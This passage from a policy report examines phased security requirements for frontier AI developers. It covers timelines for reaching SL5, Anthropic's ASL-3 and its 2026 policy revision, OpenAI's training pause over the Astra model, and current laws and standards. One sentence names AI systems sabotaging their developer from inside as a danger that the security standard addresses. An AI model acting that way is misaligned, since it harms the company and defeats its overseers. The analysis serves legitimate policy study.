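The shortest time matches Dean's forecast for an urgent government effort. Counting from December 2026, 18 months is roughly the task force's earliest date plus six months for activation, and 54 months is roughly the most cautious published estimate. A trigger after three months is also a serious possibility, because Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happened and the regulator had chosen automated AI research as the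 trigger for SL5, even the fastest of these estimates would leave a nine-month gap.

The zeros in the table assume that developers switch SL5 on before they have to. SL5 slows research, so a company might complete the long preparation and then delay activation. A company that was ready in month 30 but waited for a trigger in month 36 would not reach SL5 until month 42. The regulator could prevent this six-month gap by requiring companies to begin activation as soon as the trigger is forecast to be six months away. But those forecasts would be least reliable when AI was accelerating its own development. If the pace of progress doubled, a trigger that had seemed six months away would arrive in three.

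### How developers' own commitments have changed

The leading developers already have phased requirements in their voluntary safety policies, which tie stronger protection to more capable models. None of the three in this table promises SL5.

| Developer | Security that its policy describes | Force of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own ASL-3 protections; roughly SL4 for models that could automate research or help create novel biological weapons | Promises ASL-3; recommends SL4 to the whole industry |
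| OpenAI | A "High" security standard, with a "Critical" one to follow; safeguards during development for Critical models | Company policy, which OpenAI began rewriting in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Recommendations only |

The DeepMind entry and the description of OpenAI's security standards come from AI Lab Watch's comparison, which predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. In its framework, DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 security once AI had taken over most AI research from people, and roughly SL3 slightly before that. It also warned that whether it adopted these levels might depend on whether others did. AI Lab Watch thought OpenAI's High standard was so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had met it.

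In its current policy, Anthropic also makes stronger promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risks, it will delay development as needed to match the standard it recommends. Under a credible industry-wide regime, Anthropic would not expect participants to defend their weights against one another. This would make the required security level easier to reach, but the assumption would be dangerous if a participating state kept spying on the others.

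#### The 2025 change to ASL-3

ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, not the same as RAND's SL3. Its security half is supposed to stop most attackers from stealing weights, but it does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened its explicit exclusion of insiders from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a foreign state. Claude Opus 4, released that month, was the first model under the standard, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

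The company said these insiders mattered little to the dangers ASL-3 addressed. The danger from weapons came from many people getting unrestricted access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights. The other danger was that AI systems might sabotage the company from inside, which did not require theft.

AI Lab Watch replied that the exclusion probably covers many employees, and that many outside attackers can take over an employee's account or computer. A standard that doesn't stop insiders may therefore fail against outsiders too. The site presumes that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old version in time. The timing fits, but nobody has published direct evidence. The change left ASL-3 short of RAND's SL3 on this point, since SL3 is supposed to stop insiders.

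#### The 2026 revision

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if protections were late and adopted public goals and regular risk reports instead. It also moved SL4 from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic cited the difficulty of acting alone and two other reasons that are relevant to any phased rule. Ambiguous capability tests had made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

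Holden Karnofsky helped develop the original idea of such policies in 2023 and led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says one aim of the policies was to make companies work urgently on protections by setting conditions they had to meet before training more capable models. This partly worked. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build the ASL-3 safeguards, which it introduced at a reasonable cost and before it was certain its models needed them.

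Critics focused on the lost promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company to a mast. Others argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever the condition for pausing is met, and that people had based career decisions on the commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes to such a new kind of policy, and that his hopes had rested on governments turning these policies into law. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi concluded that the company had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because it promised only to make a good argument and would judge that argument itself.

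GovAI was more sympathetic. On balance, it preferred an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise the company would not keep. It had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let the company lower its protections if a competitor did not match them. But GovAI also worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding new safeguards.

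#### OpenAI and the Astra model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its Critical capability level, even if the company never plans to release the model. This requirement became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI found that an upcoming system called Astra might have reached that level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

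OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it intended to release. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the company was still holding back its largest planned training run. It tightened its containment and began rewriting the framework because its models were approaching the thresholds.

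OpenAI's two-week pause is evidence that a private developer will stop some training when it reaches a trigger before its protections are ready. But the pause in the worked timeline would last about 39 times as long, and OpenAI was not trying to reach SL5. A company that rewrites its policy as the highest threshold approaches may improve or weaken it, and outsiders can't tell in advance which.

The record covers only a few decisions at two companies, but it suggests that phased requirements work best when the next level is achievable. Anthropic built stronger protections because it expected to have to meet ASL-3, though it narrowed the standard shortly before applying it. When the next level seemed impossible for the company to reach alone, it dropped the obligation. A legal schedule that jumped from SL3 to SL5 could lead the regulator to drop its requirement too, so smaller steps would make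 the schedule more credible.

### What current rules and standards require

No current law makes SL5 a condition of training. The closest thing to a phased security rule is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow its safety and security chapter define the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, based on what their models can do. They may introduce protections in stages as their models become more capable. But the code does not require SL5, and developers do not need the EU's approval before they train.

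California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take a similar approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These laws help outsiders notice when a company lowers its security standard, but the company still chooses what that standard is.

Federal measures concentrate on the period just before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, explains that the June 2026 executive order directed an NSA-led group to write the framework for reviews of new models. The reviews are voluntary, though companies may feel they have little choice, and they start after the weights exist, when somebody could already have stolen them. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether a review will cover their model.

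The main proposals for new federal law would also put few limits on training. Khan explains that OpenAI's plan would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the company could release it if the evaluation ran late. Anthropic's rival plan, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic 2026), would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. It also counts the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, but that provision applies only after the weights have been stolen.

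Technical standards are at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, appeared in July 2026 and was open for public comment until 25 September. It makes basic, voluntary recommendations, such as stronger monitoring, checks on every user and device, and human approval for critical actions. The draft covers only the computing environment, leaving buildings, staff and most of the supply chain to related work, and it concludes that AI data centres still lack established security standards.

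RAND has developed an SL3 standard, which one of its researchers presented at a July 2026 workshop, in the same session where Thiergart presented the SL5 draft (NIST, 2026). An SL3 standard could be the first level of a phased rule, though some developers might first have to improve their defences. AI Lab Watch, for example, thought the measures in OpenAI's High standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better. RAND's SL3 standard has no legal force of its own, and a site that met it would still be vulnerable to the state operations that SL4 and SL5 address.

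IAPS recommends that governments develop a single standard in phases, from current best practice up to protection against sophisticated state attackers, and use it when they buy AI services or approve exports. A developer that failed to meet a required level would lose government contracts or foreign sales but could still train models.
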